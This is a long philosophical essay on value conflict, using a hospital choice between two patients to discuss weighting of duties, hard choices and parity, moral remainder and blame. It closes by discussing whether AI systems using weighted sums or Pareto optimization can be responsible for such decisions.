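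The best outcome with Ben in the bed is worth 6w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 3w. If Ana gets the bed and nobody apologizes, the outcome is worth 10w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 7w. These are equal when w = 0.6, so Ben ought to get the bed when w is below 0.6, and Ana ought to when it is above. If Ana gets the bed, the hospital ought to apologize to Ben when w is below 0.5, and ought not to when it is above. A hospital with a weight of 0.55 therefore ought to give the bed to Ben, but if Ana got it instead, the hospital ought not to apologize to him.

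At exactly 0.6, the two leading outcomes are worth 7.2 each and the others are worth less. The hospital has no duty to choose Ana and no duty to choose Ben. But it has a duty to bring about one of the two leading outcomes, so it must apologize if it chooses Ben and must not apologize if it chooses Ana.

Neither scale contains w. The promise scale measures how well the hospital treats its promises, but not how much health a promise is worth. The benefit scale does not measure promises at all. Using only the promise scale amounts to setting w at 1, and using only the benefit scale amounts to setting it at 0, but either choice is a decision about the other value that the chosen scale cannot justify.

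Even the dividing point of 0.6 depends on how we numbered the scales. If we doubled every value on the benefit scale, as we might by counting half-points, Ben would get the bed whenever w was below 0.75. If we instead replaced the promise values with 1,000, 12, 11 and 0, the dividing point would fall to about 0.006, and almost any value of w would favour Ana. The same replacement changed none of the hospital's duties when the promise scale stood alone, because it keeps the outcomes in the same order. To combine two scales, we need to know the distances between outcomes on each scale as well as their order, and how much a point on one scale is worth on the other. A committee's vote for "60 percent promises, 40 percent benefit" therefore doesn't determine who gets the bed until the committee settles what a point on each scale means.

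The hospital could try to estimate w from its past decisions. If it has usually given the bed to the patient in Ben's position, and has not apologized to that patient when the bed went to someone else, its weight has been between 0.5 and 0.6. Any program that learns from past allocations makes such an estimate, whether or not it stores the result as a single number. But the hospital would learn only how it has been weighing promises, so if its staff had given them too little weight for years, the estimate would reproduce that mistake.

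Levi's test can narrow the options without fixing w. Suppose the hospital has not ruled out any weight between 0 and 1. Giving Ben the bed with an apology is best at low weights, and giving Ana the bed without one is best at high weights, so both are admissible. Giving Ben the bed without an apology is inadmissible because it is worse on both scales than giving it to him with one. Giving Ana the bed and apologizing to Ben is also inadmissible because no weight makes it the best option, even though no other outcome is better on both scales.

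Again the result depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If that outcome were worth 9.9 on the promise scale instead of 9, it would be best for weights between about 0.56 and 0.91, even though the order of the outcomes would be the same. So even the claim that the hospital has only two serious options depends on fairly precise judgments about how bad an unnecessary apology is.

### Whether there is a correct weight

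The hospital needs a value for w but does not have one. There may still be a correct value that a wiser committee would find.

The simplest reason to think so is that every value might reduce to one. John Stuart Mill held that if morality had several fundamental principles, they would have to be ranked, and he made happiness the single standard. On this view, breaking the promise is bad because it would upset Ana and make other patients trust the hospital less. How much weight a promise deserves then becomes a factual question about the effects of breaking it. The answer may be hard to estimate, but it does not require a separate judgment about what promises are worth.

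But reducing promises to happiness changes how much they matter. If only one clinician knew about the promise and Ana had forgotten it, breaking it would upset nobody and damage nobody's trust. The promise would then count for nothing, which most people find hard to accept. Happiness also may not be a single quantity in the required sense. Somebody must still compare Ana's relief from pain with an extra year of life for Ben, which can be as difficult as comparing health with promises.

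W. D. Ross rejected the reduction in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude and doing good to others, and called them prima facie duties. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another can outweigh it. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, while another act would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thought one extra unit clearly would not justify breaking the promise, although a much greater difference might. He also thought a person should break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose if doing so could prevent a serious accident.

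These examples show that Ross gave promises some weight of their own but didn't rank them above every benefit. He offered no general order of duties and no formula for weighing them. A person has to judge in each case which duty is more pressing. Ross believed that we can be certain of the basic duties, but never of what they require of us all things considered.

On this view, there is a right answer about Ana and Ben, but no single w for the hospital to apply to every patient. A solemn promise to a frightened patient might deserve more weight than a receptionist's casual assurance. Critics object that judgment without a rule is hard to check, since two experienced doctors can disagree and neither can show the other where the mistake is. Ross could reply that people also disagree about the rules meant to replace judgment. Still, without a method, it is hard to tell a case with a hidden right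 answer from one with none.

Some philosophers believe that in some cases, called hard choices, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose the clinician has thought about every aspect of the case and neither giving the bed to Ana nor giving it to Ben seems better. The clinician can test whether the options are equally good by imagining a slight improvement for Ben, such as going home a day earlier. If the original options were equally good, this improvement would make giving Ben the bed better, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. If the clinician still cannot say that it is better, the original options were not equally good.

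This is known as the small-improvement argument, and it relies heavily on how the options seem to the clinician. One option might be better even if nobody can tell. Then there is a correct weight, and the small improvement fails to settle the choice only because the clinician can't compare the options precisely enough. John Broome proposes instead that "better than" is vague. Just as there may be no definite fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, there may be none about whether the promise or the benefit matters more.

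If hard choices exist, their options may be incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. Ruth Chang argues that many such options are comparable but on a par. She defines parity as a fourth relation of value, which can hold between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She begins with an imaginary painter, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She holds that such a small difference cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Since Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, so is every other painter in the series, including Michelangelo. If Michelangelo is neither more creative than Mozart, nor less creative, nor equally creative, the two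 must be related in some fourth way.

The hospital case has the same form. If Ben would gain almost nothing from the bed, keeping the promise to Ana is clearly better. We can then raise his benefit a little at a time until we reach the original case. If no small increase makes the promise and the benefit incomparable, they are comparable in the original case too. That assumption about small increases is the weak point. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but taking enough grains does. A critic can say that comparability also ends somewhere along the series, even though no single step seems to end it.

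We can model a hard choice by replacing the exact weight with a range of acceptable weights. Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly analyses parity as a relation between options when it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose any weight from 0.55 to 0.65 is acceptable, with some of these weights favouring Ben and others Ana. If an improvement raises the benefit of giving Ben the bed with an apology from 9 to 9.1, the dividing point moves from 0.6 to about 0.604. This is still within the range, so the choice remains hard. The benefit would have to rise above about 10.4 before every acceptable weight favoured Ben. If the only correct weight were exactly 0.6, any improvement would settle the choice.

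Hard choices of this kind differ from the dilemmas that van Fraassen wanted logic to allow. Suppose we drop his assumption that values lie on a single line but keep the rest of his 1972 rule. If the best outcome for Ana and the best outcome for Ben are incomparable or on a par, neither has a higher value, so the hospital has no duty to choose Ana and no duty to choose Ben. Dropping the assumption removes duties but never makes two of them conflict. A conflict requires separate sources of duty, like van Fraassen's imperatives, each of which keeps its authority when the hospital follows the other. Whether the hospital has wronged Ana by choosing Ben depends on whether the case is a hard choice or a conflict of duties, and two scales with a range of weights fit both descriptions.

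### Whether someone who knows the values can find the answer

Ross accepted that the values and the facts together determine what the hospital ought to do, but he doubted that somebody who knows the values can work it out. If he was right, two cases that are alike in every relevant respect must have the same right answer, but no calculation from a list of duties will reliably find it. The clinician may also lack the facts. She may know how to weigh Ben's recovery against a promise, for instance, without knowing how likely he is to recover.

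If the choice is hard, the hospital may choose either patient. With any weight from 0.55 to 0.65, it ought to apologize to Ana if Ben gets the bed, and ought not to apologize to Ben if Ana gets it. In this sense, the values determine all of the hospital's obligations but leave the choice open. Chang believes that people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option.

This affects what counts as evidence of a mistake. Suppose a doctor faces the same choice twice, and gives the bed to a patient like Ana on Monday and to a patient like Ben on Tuesday. If every case has one right answer, she was wrong at least once. If the choice is hard, she may have been right both times, although the patients could still complain that they deserved consistent treatment. A program with a fixed weight of 0.3 will choose the patient like Ben both times, but its consistency is not evidence that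 0.3 is correct.

Such a program registers a tie only if the totals match exactly. A program can at least report when a given range of weights does not settle a case, although some critics argue that machines cannot recognize hard choices at all. Each total changes at a constant rate as w changes, so an outcome that is best at both ends of the range is also best everywhere between them. The program only needs to calculate the totals at the ends, 0.55 and 0.65. At 0.55 the best outcome is Ben with an apology, worth 7.35, and at 0.65 it is Ana without one, worth 7.55, so the program can refer the case to a clinician. If somebody had given it a range from 0.4 to 0.55 instead, it would have assigned the bed to Ben without referring the case to anyone.

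## Whether any agent can be responsible for resolving a value conflict

One reason to refer a hard case to a clinician is that she can answer for the decision afterwards, but some argue that nobody can. If the hospital has a duty to each of two patients and can't fulfil both, the clinician will do wrong whatever she decides, and it seems unfair to blame her for that. If the reasons favour neither patient, her choice seems no more her own than the result of a coin toss.

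### The conflict, the choice and the loss

The doctor may be responsible for only part of what happened. Suppose a ward manager promised Ana the bed on Thursday, knowing that the unit usually fills up at the weekend. On Saturday, the doctor on duty has to choose. The manager is responsible for creating the conflict, and the doctor is responsible for how she resolves it. If the doctor had made the promise herself, she would be responsible for both, but her choice on Saturday could still be a good one.

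Aquinas held that a person could face a moral dilemma only if her own earlier wrongdoing had caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, modern philosophers who reject dilemmas disagree about whether even this kind is possible. Suppose the hospital carelessly promised the same bed to both patients. Alan Donagan could say that the hospital will now do wrong whichever promise it keeps, and that this is not a flaw in morality, because things can go wrong once people break moral rules. Thomas Hill thinks that morality must tell even a wrongdoer how to act rightly from now on. On his view, the hospital can still choose rightly, and any blame is for having made both promises.

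Bernard Williams, whose 1965 article "Ethical Consistency" did much to start the modern debate, accepted that some conflicts are the agent's own fault. But he thought it incredible that all of them are (quoted in Matchett 2011, *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*). Ben may need the bed because of a car crash that nobody at the hospital could have foreseen.

The doctor controls only which patient bears the loss, and that loss may turn out worse than anyone had reason to expect, for instance if Ana develops a rare complication overnight.

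### When both options seem wrong

The argument from unavoidability runs as follows:

1. The hospital has a duty to give Ana the bed and a duty to give it to Ben, and neither duty overrides the other.
2. There is only one bed, so the doctor will breach one of these duties whatever she does.
3. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame the doctor for the breach.

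The conclusion is ambiguous. The doctor could not avoid breaching some duty, but she could have avoided breaching her duty to Ana by giving Ana the bed. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes Williams making the same point, that a person in a conflict cannot do both things but can do either one. On this argument, the doctor is not to blame for the fact that somebody lost out, but she can still be blamed for how she chose who did. If she chose Ben because he plays golf with her husband, she cannot defend herself by pointing out that there was only one bed.

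The word "necessity" can hide this distinction. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon the Greek expedition to Troy. As Fives (2024) recounts, commentators objected that Agamemnon could not both act from necessity and be responsible. Williams thought this objection relied on ideas typical of modern moral philosophy, which do not suit the play. Similarly, a doctor who says "I had no choice" about giving Ben the bed usually means the reasons for it were overwhelming. She still made the decision for those reasons, and Ana's family can ask her about them.

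A doctor who chose conscientiously has a better complaint. If she deserves blame for letting Ana down, and would have deserved it just as much for letting Ben down, she could not have avoided blame. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) uses this complaint to argue that such situations do not exist. He defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which the agent does wrong whatever she does, where "wrong" means that blame or guilt would be appropriate. His leading example is Sophie, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi camp tells her to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Sayre-McCord thinks that anyone who says Sophie did wrong is mistaking a victim for a wrongdoer.

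Sayre-McCord's argument starts with any moral theory on which dilemmas are possible but demanding the impossible is unfair. We can write a "fairer counterpart" of that theory. Wherever the original requires A and also requires B, although nobody can do both, the counterpart requires only that the agent do A or B. Everything else stays the same, including any plurality of values. The counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards, because it makes no impossible demands. Sayre-McCord concludes that we have reason to accept it and to reject dilemmas. On the counterpart, the doctor has a single duty to choose one of the two patients, as on Horty's second account, but the duty rests on fairness instead of logic.

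One can object that a morality without dilemmas might be better, but the morality we have may still contain them. Similarly, two lawyers who agree that a statute is unfair have found a reason to change it, but it is still the law. Sayre-McCord replies that the comparison fails, because working out what morality requires includes working out which principles have a legitimate claim on us. Evidence that a principle is unfair is therefore evidence that it is not a moral principle. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that duties come from attachments we do not choose, since they expect some duties to be unfair.

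Even if the argument succeeds, it removes only blame and guilt. Sayre-McCord accepts that a person who rightly breaks a promise can owe an apology, because she has disappointed a legitimate expectation. He cites Adam Smith's view that people who commit terrible offences out of ignorance, as Oedipus did, are "piacular", meaning that they have something to atone for although they are not guilty at all.

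### What regret can prove

Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas exist by appealing to how people feel after choosing. The usual illustration is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. He will feel remorse about his mother if he leaves and about failing to fight if he stays, and the remorse will be fitting in either case. But remorse is fitting only for somebody who has done wrong, so he will do wrong whatever he does.

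The argument depends on a feeling that implies wrongdoing, which means thinking that one ought not to have done what one did. Matchett quotes Williams's own warning that this is not the same as regret at having had to do something distressing.

The argument also depends on this feeling fitting both choices, which is doubtful in the hospital case. Giving Ben the bed breaks the doctor's promise to Ana, while giving it to Ana denies Ben a benefit that nobody promised him. Sayre-McCord points out that someone choosing among needy people does not face a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on her help. The argument therefore applies here only if Ben has such a claim, perhaps because he is already the doctor's patient.

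The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two further objections from opponents. One is that regret and remorse can feel the same. In an example from Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused, but she will rightly not believe that she did wrong. Remorse consists partly in the belief that one has done wrong, so anyone who says that remorse is fitting for Sartre's student has already assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

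The other objection is that people often owe something to those they have disappointed, even when they have done nothing wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team, then encourages Belinda and gives her tips for improving. The coach faces no conflict of duties and helps Belinda out of ordinary decency.

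Guilt can seem natural even where no one was at fault. Terrance McConnell imagines Bill, a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled skids under his car, too suddenly for Bill to have seen him coming. We would still find it disturbing if Bill calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Some moral psychologists explain such feelings as automatic reactions to breaking a rule that normally holds, even when breaking it was justified. If they are right, the doctor's guilt about Ana is evidence that she has learned to keep her promises, but not that she should have kept this one.

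Promises give Williams and Marcus a stronger case than feelings do. *The Promise of the Impossible* compares Williams with the philosopher Adolf Reinach, who held that a promise creates a claim that only the person who received the promise can waive. The paper quotes Reinach's view that the claim survives even when the promise has become impossible to keep. This explains why Ana's claim outlasts the decision to give Ben the bed, regardless of anyone's feelings. But Reinach distinguished the obligations that promises create from moral obligations. Ana's surviving claim means that the hospital still owes her something, but it leaves open whether the doctor acted wrongly.

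The cases and feelings do establish that an adequate theory must leave room for a moral remainder, something still owed or regretted after a conflict has been resolved, even correctly. Hardly anyone would approve of a doctor who gave Ana's bed away and then walked past her without a word. But a doctor could feel terrible and apologize whether or not she was guilty, so we cannot infer guilt from the feeling or the apology. Puzzling examples are also inconclusive. If we cannot say which duty Sartre's student should fulfil, it may be because neither prevails, or because we do not know which one does.

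Sophie's case is harder to explain away, because she has the same duty to save each child, and a duty cannot override itself. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that she ought to save one child or the other, like a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. The comparison is imperfect, since the rescuer only fails to help one swimmer, while Sophie must condemn a child. The doctor is in the rescuer's position as long as the bed is empty. If the doctor had to move Ana out of the bed to make room for Ben, the doctor's position would be more like Sophie's.

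Marcus thought that duties can conflict even when the rules behind them are consistent. She called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. With two free beds, the hospital could keep its promise to Ana and also treat Ben, so its principles are consistent by her definition. According to 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)*, she held that regret about the neglected duty shows that it was still a genuine duty. In her 1980 article "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency", Marcus concluded that because circumstances produce these conflicts, we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer arise.

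The hospital could follow this advice by keeping a bed in reserve, or by promising Ana a bed "unless somebody in greater danger needs it". However, a reserve bed may stand empty while patients wait, and a conditional promise will reassure Ana less. Ana's loss is a reason to prevent such conflicts even if the doctor did nothing wrong, so the advice is sensible whether or not dilemmas exist and cannot count as evidence for them.

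### Accepting failures that nobody could avoid

Lisa Tessman accepts that people can fail morally through no fault of their own. She distinguishes negotiable moral requirements, where some other good can make up for a failure, from non-negotiable ones, where failure causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can offset. The promise to Ana is negotiable if going without the bed means an uncomfortable night for her. But if both patients will die without the bed, the doctor faces two non-negotiable requirements and will fail to meet one of them.

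An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine defends a similar view and explains how there could be duties that nobody can fulfil. It argues that we construct morality out of what we care about, and that we care about more than we can protect. In one example, an aid worker has handed out all his food, water and medicine and has to turn away dozens of people still waiting. On this view, he is responsible for failing them even though he could not have done otherwise, but he acted with integrity and has lost none of his dignity. Friends who tell him it was not his fault deny a responsibility that he rightly sees, though he would also be wrong to conclude that he is a monster.

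It is unclear what "responsible" adds here. If nobody should condemn the aid worker, and he should not despise himself, his position looks much like Bill's. A defender could answer that Bill never chose to harm anyone, while the aid worker knowingly turned away people whose needs he took himself to be responsible for meeting. That difference makes the aid worker answerable to them, but not obviously blameworthy. Sayre-McCord argues only against serious blame and guilt, and says that impossible demands are much less worrying when little follows from failing to meet them. He therefore has less reason to object to a view on which the agent has failed but should not be condemned.

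Political philosophers discuss a related problem called "dirty hands", in which an act is right overall but the agent still does something wrong by performing it. Michael Walzer's example from 1973 is a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a prisoner who may know where bombs are hidden. Critics say it is irrational to call one act both right and wrong. Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, defends the idea as a clash between core moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams had already argued that reason requires us to see conflicts between factual beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but does not require us to see conflicts between ethical demands that way. The idea also seems less contradictory if "right" refers to what the politician should do and "wrong" to what she did to the prisoner.

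Many of these writers would not count Ana's case as one of dirty hands. Some require that the agent be forced to further another person's evil plans, and others require an especially grave wrong. But Nick also argues that political leaders share responsibility for what they do with the other officials and many citizens who contribute to it, in different degrees. This applies to hospitals too. A doctor who follows an allocation policy shares responsibility for Ana's loss with the managers who wrote the policy and the officials who decided how many beds to fund. But if the policy left the final choice to her, she cannot pass that choice on to them.

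### When the reasons favour neither patient

In a hard choice, the doctor may do nothing wrong whichever patient she picks. The doubt is whether the choice is really hers:

1. Her reasons favour neither Ben nor Ana.
2. Her reasons therefore do not explain why she chose Ben over Ana.
3. Something else must explain it, such as her mood or the order of the files on her desk.
4. People are responsible for a choice only if their reasons explain it.
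5. The doctor is therefore not responsible for choosing Ben over Ana.

The fourth step demands too much. The doctor had a good reason to give Ben the bed, since he would benefit from it more. She only lacked a reason that favoured him over Ana once she had taken the promise into account. If Ana's family ask her to explain, she can tell them what counted on each side and admit that neither outweighed the other. She also knew what she was doing, could have chosen Ana, and would have done so if a new test had shown that Ben did not need intensive care. This is enough to make her answerable for the decision. The argument does show that she deserves no special credit for picking Ben or blame for not picking Ana.

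Chang believes that the doctor can supply the missing reason herself. Chang (2017) distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the will, from will-based reasons, which people create by committing to some feature of an option. Someone whose given reasons for becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher are on a par can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. The excitement then gives her a new reason, and she may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Likewise, the doctor could commit to keeping her promises to patients, and so have most reason to give Ana the bed. She can do this only because the given reasons left the choice open. If Ben would die without the bed and Ana would merely be uncomfortable, no commitment to promises could justify choosing Ana.

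*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) argues for this power. Chang argues that a commitment is an act of willing something to be a reason, rather than a belief, a desire or a plan. Such an act presupposes that one can create a reason by willing it, just as stipulating what a new word means presupposes that one can give it a meaning that way. If the resulting reason came from some independent moral principle instead, that principle would have to grant people a reason on the condition that they try to create it themselves, while implying that they cannot. Chang finds such a principle implausible, and concludes that if commitments change our reasons, they do so through the will.

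A sceptic can deny that acts of will change our reasons, and say that they change only our plans or what we care about. Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that powers to create reasons by willing "seem mysterious".

The sceptic can also ask why the doctor committed to keeping promises rather than to doing the most good. Her given reasons did not require this, so the commitment looks as arbitrary as the choice it was meant to support. Chang would answer that committing is something the doctor does, and that it helps make her the agent she is. If every reason came from outside us, being rational would consist only of discovering and following them. In Chang's view, people govern themselves most fully in the choices that given reasons leave open. Neither her account of ownership nor the sceptic's fourth step has been proved.

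Chang's proposal fits choices about careers and marriages better than it fits allocating hospital beds. She says that will-based reasons are reasons only for the person who creates them, so the doctor's commitment to keeping promises gives Ben no reason to accept the result. The commitment can also lapse at any moment, so it gives no assurance that the doctor will treat the next patient the same way. A hospital could do better by announcing how much weight it gives to promises. Patients would come to rely on the announcement, and their reliance would be a reason that anybody could recognize. Chang allows for such effects, but the reason then comes from the patients' expectations and not from the will alone.

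It is also unclear how much commitment a hard choice demands. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that the relation between the options can make it permissible to toss a coin when they are incomparable, but never when the choice is hard. Yet her earlier article accepts "drifting" as a rational response to a hard choice. To drift is to choose an option without putting oneself behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest. A doctor who drifts towards whichever patient's file is on top does not seem to choose any better than one who tosses a coin. The coin at least gives Ana and Ben an equal chance, and that fairness may be a reason to use it.

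### What a responsible doctor has to do

On all of these views, the doctor must recognize the conflict, which means knowing about the promise and Ben's condition and understanding that both count. Writers on dirty hands often treat a lack of distress as a sign that the agent has not understood the choice, and Sayre-McCord observes that the more easily Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter, the more vicious he seems. But distress is only a sign of understanding, since a doctor making her fortieth allocation of the month may feel very little and still know exactly what Ana is losing.

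She also has to weigh what is at stake, although the positions differ on what weighing can achieve. For Ross, she weighs to judge which duty prevails. For Chang, she must weigh before she commits, because a commitment can settle the matter only after the given reasons have failed to. For Tessman, weighing may identify the less terrible option, but it cannot cancel a non-negotiable requirement. In the essay from The Philosophers' Magazine, the parents of two chronically ill children can afford treatment for only one. They sensibly choose the sicker child, but the other child still suffers.

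After deciding, the doctor has to stand by her choice. For most of these philosophers, this means acknowledging that the decision was hers and giving her real reasons, without pretending that the policy or the shortage settled the matter. Chang's ideal is more demanding because the doctor would also commit herself to one of the values. In a discussion of Chang's work on medical decisions, the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities concludes that it makes sense to deliberate hard and choose actively even when the other reasons have run out. The doctor can still revise her choice. If Ben recovers faster than expected, she can move him and give Ana the bed.

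Finally, somebody has to make amends. Ross, Sayre-McCord and Tessman can all accept this, although they disagree about whether the doctor did anything wrong. If Reinach was right about promises, only Ana can release the hospital from its promise, so the doctor cannot declare that a bed on Monday will do instead. The hospital made the promise, so the apology need not come from the doctor, but whoever delivers it should be able to tell Ana why Ben got the bed. Marcus's advice adds a duty to change, before the next busy weekend, how the hospital makes promises. That duty falls mainly on the managers, since a doctor on a Saturday shift cannot rewrite the policy or open another bed.

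## Arguments against holding artificial systems responsible

Critics of artificial systems doubt that a program can recognize a value conflict, weigh what is at stake and stand by its choice, as a responsible doctor must. Some conclude that a program cannot be responsible for a decision, while others conclude only that people should not leave the decision to it. Neither conclusion implies the other. A coin is not responsible for anything, yet a hospital might be right to toss one to choose between two patients. A stranger who wandered onto the ward should not make that choice, but she could be fully responsible for it if she did.

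### Objections that apply to any decision

If an artificial system cannot be responsible for anything, it cannot be responsible for resolving a value conflict. Carissa Véliz argues along these lines in *Moral Zombies* (2021):

1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
3. Artificial systems feel nothing.
4. Artificial systems therefore cannot act for moral reasons, and are not morally responsible for what they do.

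Critics can reject the second premise. A doctor who feels nothing for Ana may still understand that a promise counts in Ana's favour, act on it and explain why. Véliz could answer that this doctor has felt pain and disappointment herself, while a program has only processed descriptions of them. The two sides would then disagree about whether understanding a reason requires experience or only the ability to use the reason correctly.

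Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a system can choose correctly without responding to reasons. A human driver and a self-driving program may both choose to arrive late rather than run a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian, and both may stick to that choice when the details change. Wang thinks only the driver responds to a reason, because doing so requires thoughts that are about something, and no known AI has any. Someone who believes that a state's function makes it a thought would disagree. Both arguments concern what systems lack now, so they would not apply to a future system that could feel and think.

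In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that weapons that choose their own targets cannot be responsible for war crimes. He holds that an agent can be responsible for a war crime only if we could punish it, and that punishment must be able to make it suffer, which a machine cannot do. The link between responsibility and punishment is the argument's weak point, because a general who orders a massacre and dies the same day is beyond punishment but still to blame. Sparrow could reply that the general was at least the kind of being that punishment can hurt. Even so, the argument applies only to blameworthiness. Colleagues can fairly ask a doctor to justify a decision without any power or wish to punish her, so a machine that cannot suffer might still be answerable for its decisions.

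A 2023 paper in *AI and Ethics* compares designing a program to covertly manipulating a person. If a neuroscientist secretly altered the doctor's brain so that she valued promises above everything else and gave Ana the bed, most people would excuse the doctor, because someone else planted the values she acted on. If building the same priority into a program is no different, we should excuse the program too.

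But designers rarely aim at a particular decision, and when a program learns its priorities from past cases, perhaps nobody chose them. Such training is more like an upbringing than a brain operation, and we don't excuse every adult whose parents shaped her values. Wolf's JoJo, whom a dictator raised to be like himself, is a harder case. Anyone who blames JoJo because his cruelty is now his own can blame a designed machine for the same reason. Unlike Véliz's and Sparrow's arguments, this one would excuse even a sentient machine, though not its makers, provided that they deliberately chose its values.

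### Reducing a conflict to one number

Value conflict raises difficulties of its own. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Chang's idea of parity:

1. Machine learning requires an objective function, which scores each result with a single number.
2. Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal.
3. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal.
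4. An objective function therefore cannot represent options on a par, and AI cannot resolve the choice between them.

Weighted-sum optimization is a common way to produce the single number. The program adds up each option's weighted scores, as in the hospital's table, and picks the option with the best total. Wang's example is a self-driving car that repeatedly chooses a path by combining safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into one score. Engineers adjust the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks.

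On the hospital's two invented scales, if the weight makes Ana and Ben tie, any improvement for Ben makes the program pick him, although a doctor who found the original choice hard would probably still find it hard. No weight lets the program report that neither option is better but the two are not equal.

Goodman's conclusion is still too broad, because the number in his first premise need not measure how desirable the options are. During training, an objective function measures how well a program does its task. The task could be to sort pairs of options into four groups: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are on a par. A program that sorted every pair correctly would get a perfect score without assigning a number to Ana or Ben. Goodman equates the objective function with a measure of the options' desirability only when the program's purpose is to find the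 best one. His argument therefore rules out a common design, but not other kinds of AI.

He also doubts that a program could learn a person's values by watching her choose, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. If the doctor's preference forms only when she commits herself, there is no preference to learn beforehand. In support, Goodman cites work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. People can rank two things differently when they choose between them than when they price each one. This is a problem for programs that assume stable preferences, but it is weak evidence of parity, since the people in these studies may have made mistakes.

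Goodman's further claim, that AI should not resolve hard choices, rests on an example about fairness. A company wants its hiring program to be fair to both sexes. One definition of fairness, equal opportunity, requires that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of being recommended. Another, demographic parity, requires that male and female applicants have the same chance overall, whether or not they are qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. If the program recommends exactly the qualified applicants, it satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. To satisfy both, it would have to recommend some unqualified women.

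Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that three conditions behind many definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that delegating the choice to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but one of them might still be better for this company. Likewise, the hospital cannot satisfy both Ana and Ben, but this alone does not put their claims on a par. Even if the definitions are on a par, Goodman has given a reason for people to make the decision themselves. A company could reserve the decision for its board whether or not a program could make it responsibly.

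### What a list of trade-offs leaves out

Pareto optimization uses no weights. The program discards any option if another is better on at least one scale and no worse on any other, then lists the rest. In the hospital case, it discards giving Ben the bed without an apology and keeps the other three outcomes.

One of those three is giving Ana the bed and apologizing to Ben. Levi's test excluded it because no weight makes it best. It scores 9 on promises and 4 on benefit. A lottery with a 75% chance of giving Ana the bed without an apology and a 25% chance of giving it to Ben with one would average 9 on promises and 4.5 on benefit. So whatever the weights, at least one of the lottery's two outcomes has a higher total than the excluded option. The two methods therefore disagree about which options to consider, even before the question of which is best.

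Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used the Pareto method to study liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical records from the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers compared the rules by total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the recipients' illness. They eliminated the rules that did worse on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks the patients whenever a liver becomes available. The conflict between urgency and distance no longer appears in individual cases, because the people who chose the rule have already settled it.

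Wang does not object to this use of the method, but the list does not show which of the remaining choices are hard. Suppose Ben will die without the bed, and the benefit of giving it to him is 900 instead of 9. Both outcomes in which Ana gets the bed stay on the list because they are still better on the promise scale, although hardly any doctor would hesitate to give Ben the bed.

The list also does not distinguish hard choices from ties. A shopper might choose between two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and another with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits, so both stay on the list. This happens if the shopper likes them equally, which is a tie, and also if the shopper finds neither better and an extra orange would not settle it, which is a hard choice. A hospital that receives a list with Ana's and Ben's names cannot tell from it whether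 to toss a coin, deliberate further or give Ben the bed at once.

Wang argues that these limits are a reason not to leave value conflicts to optimizers. Optimizers cannot identify hard choices, and people who delegate decisions need programs that can. One reason is that often no exact set of weights is correct, so experts could all be certain that a choice is hard while the program still ranks the options. People may also distrust a decision-maker that never hesitates. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, we would have wondered what was wrong with him.

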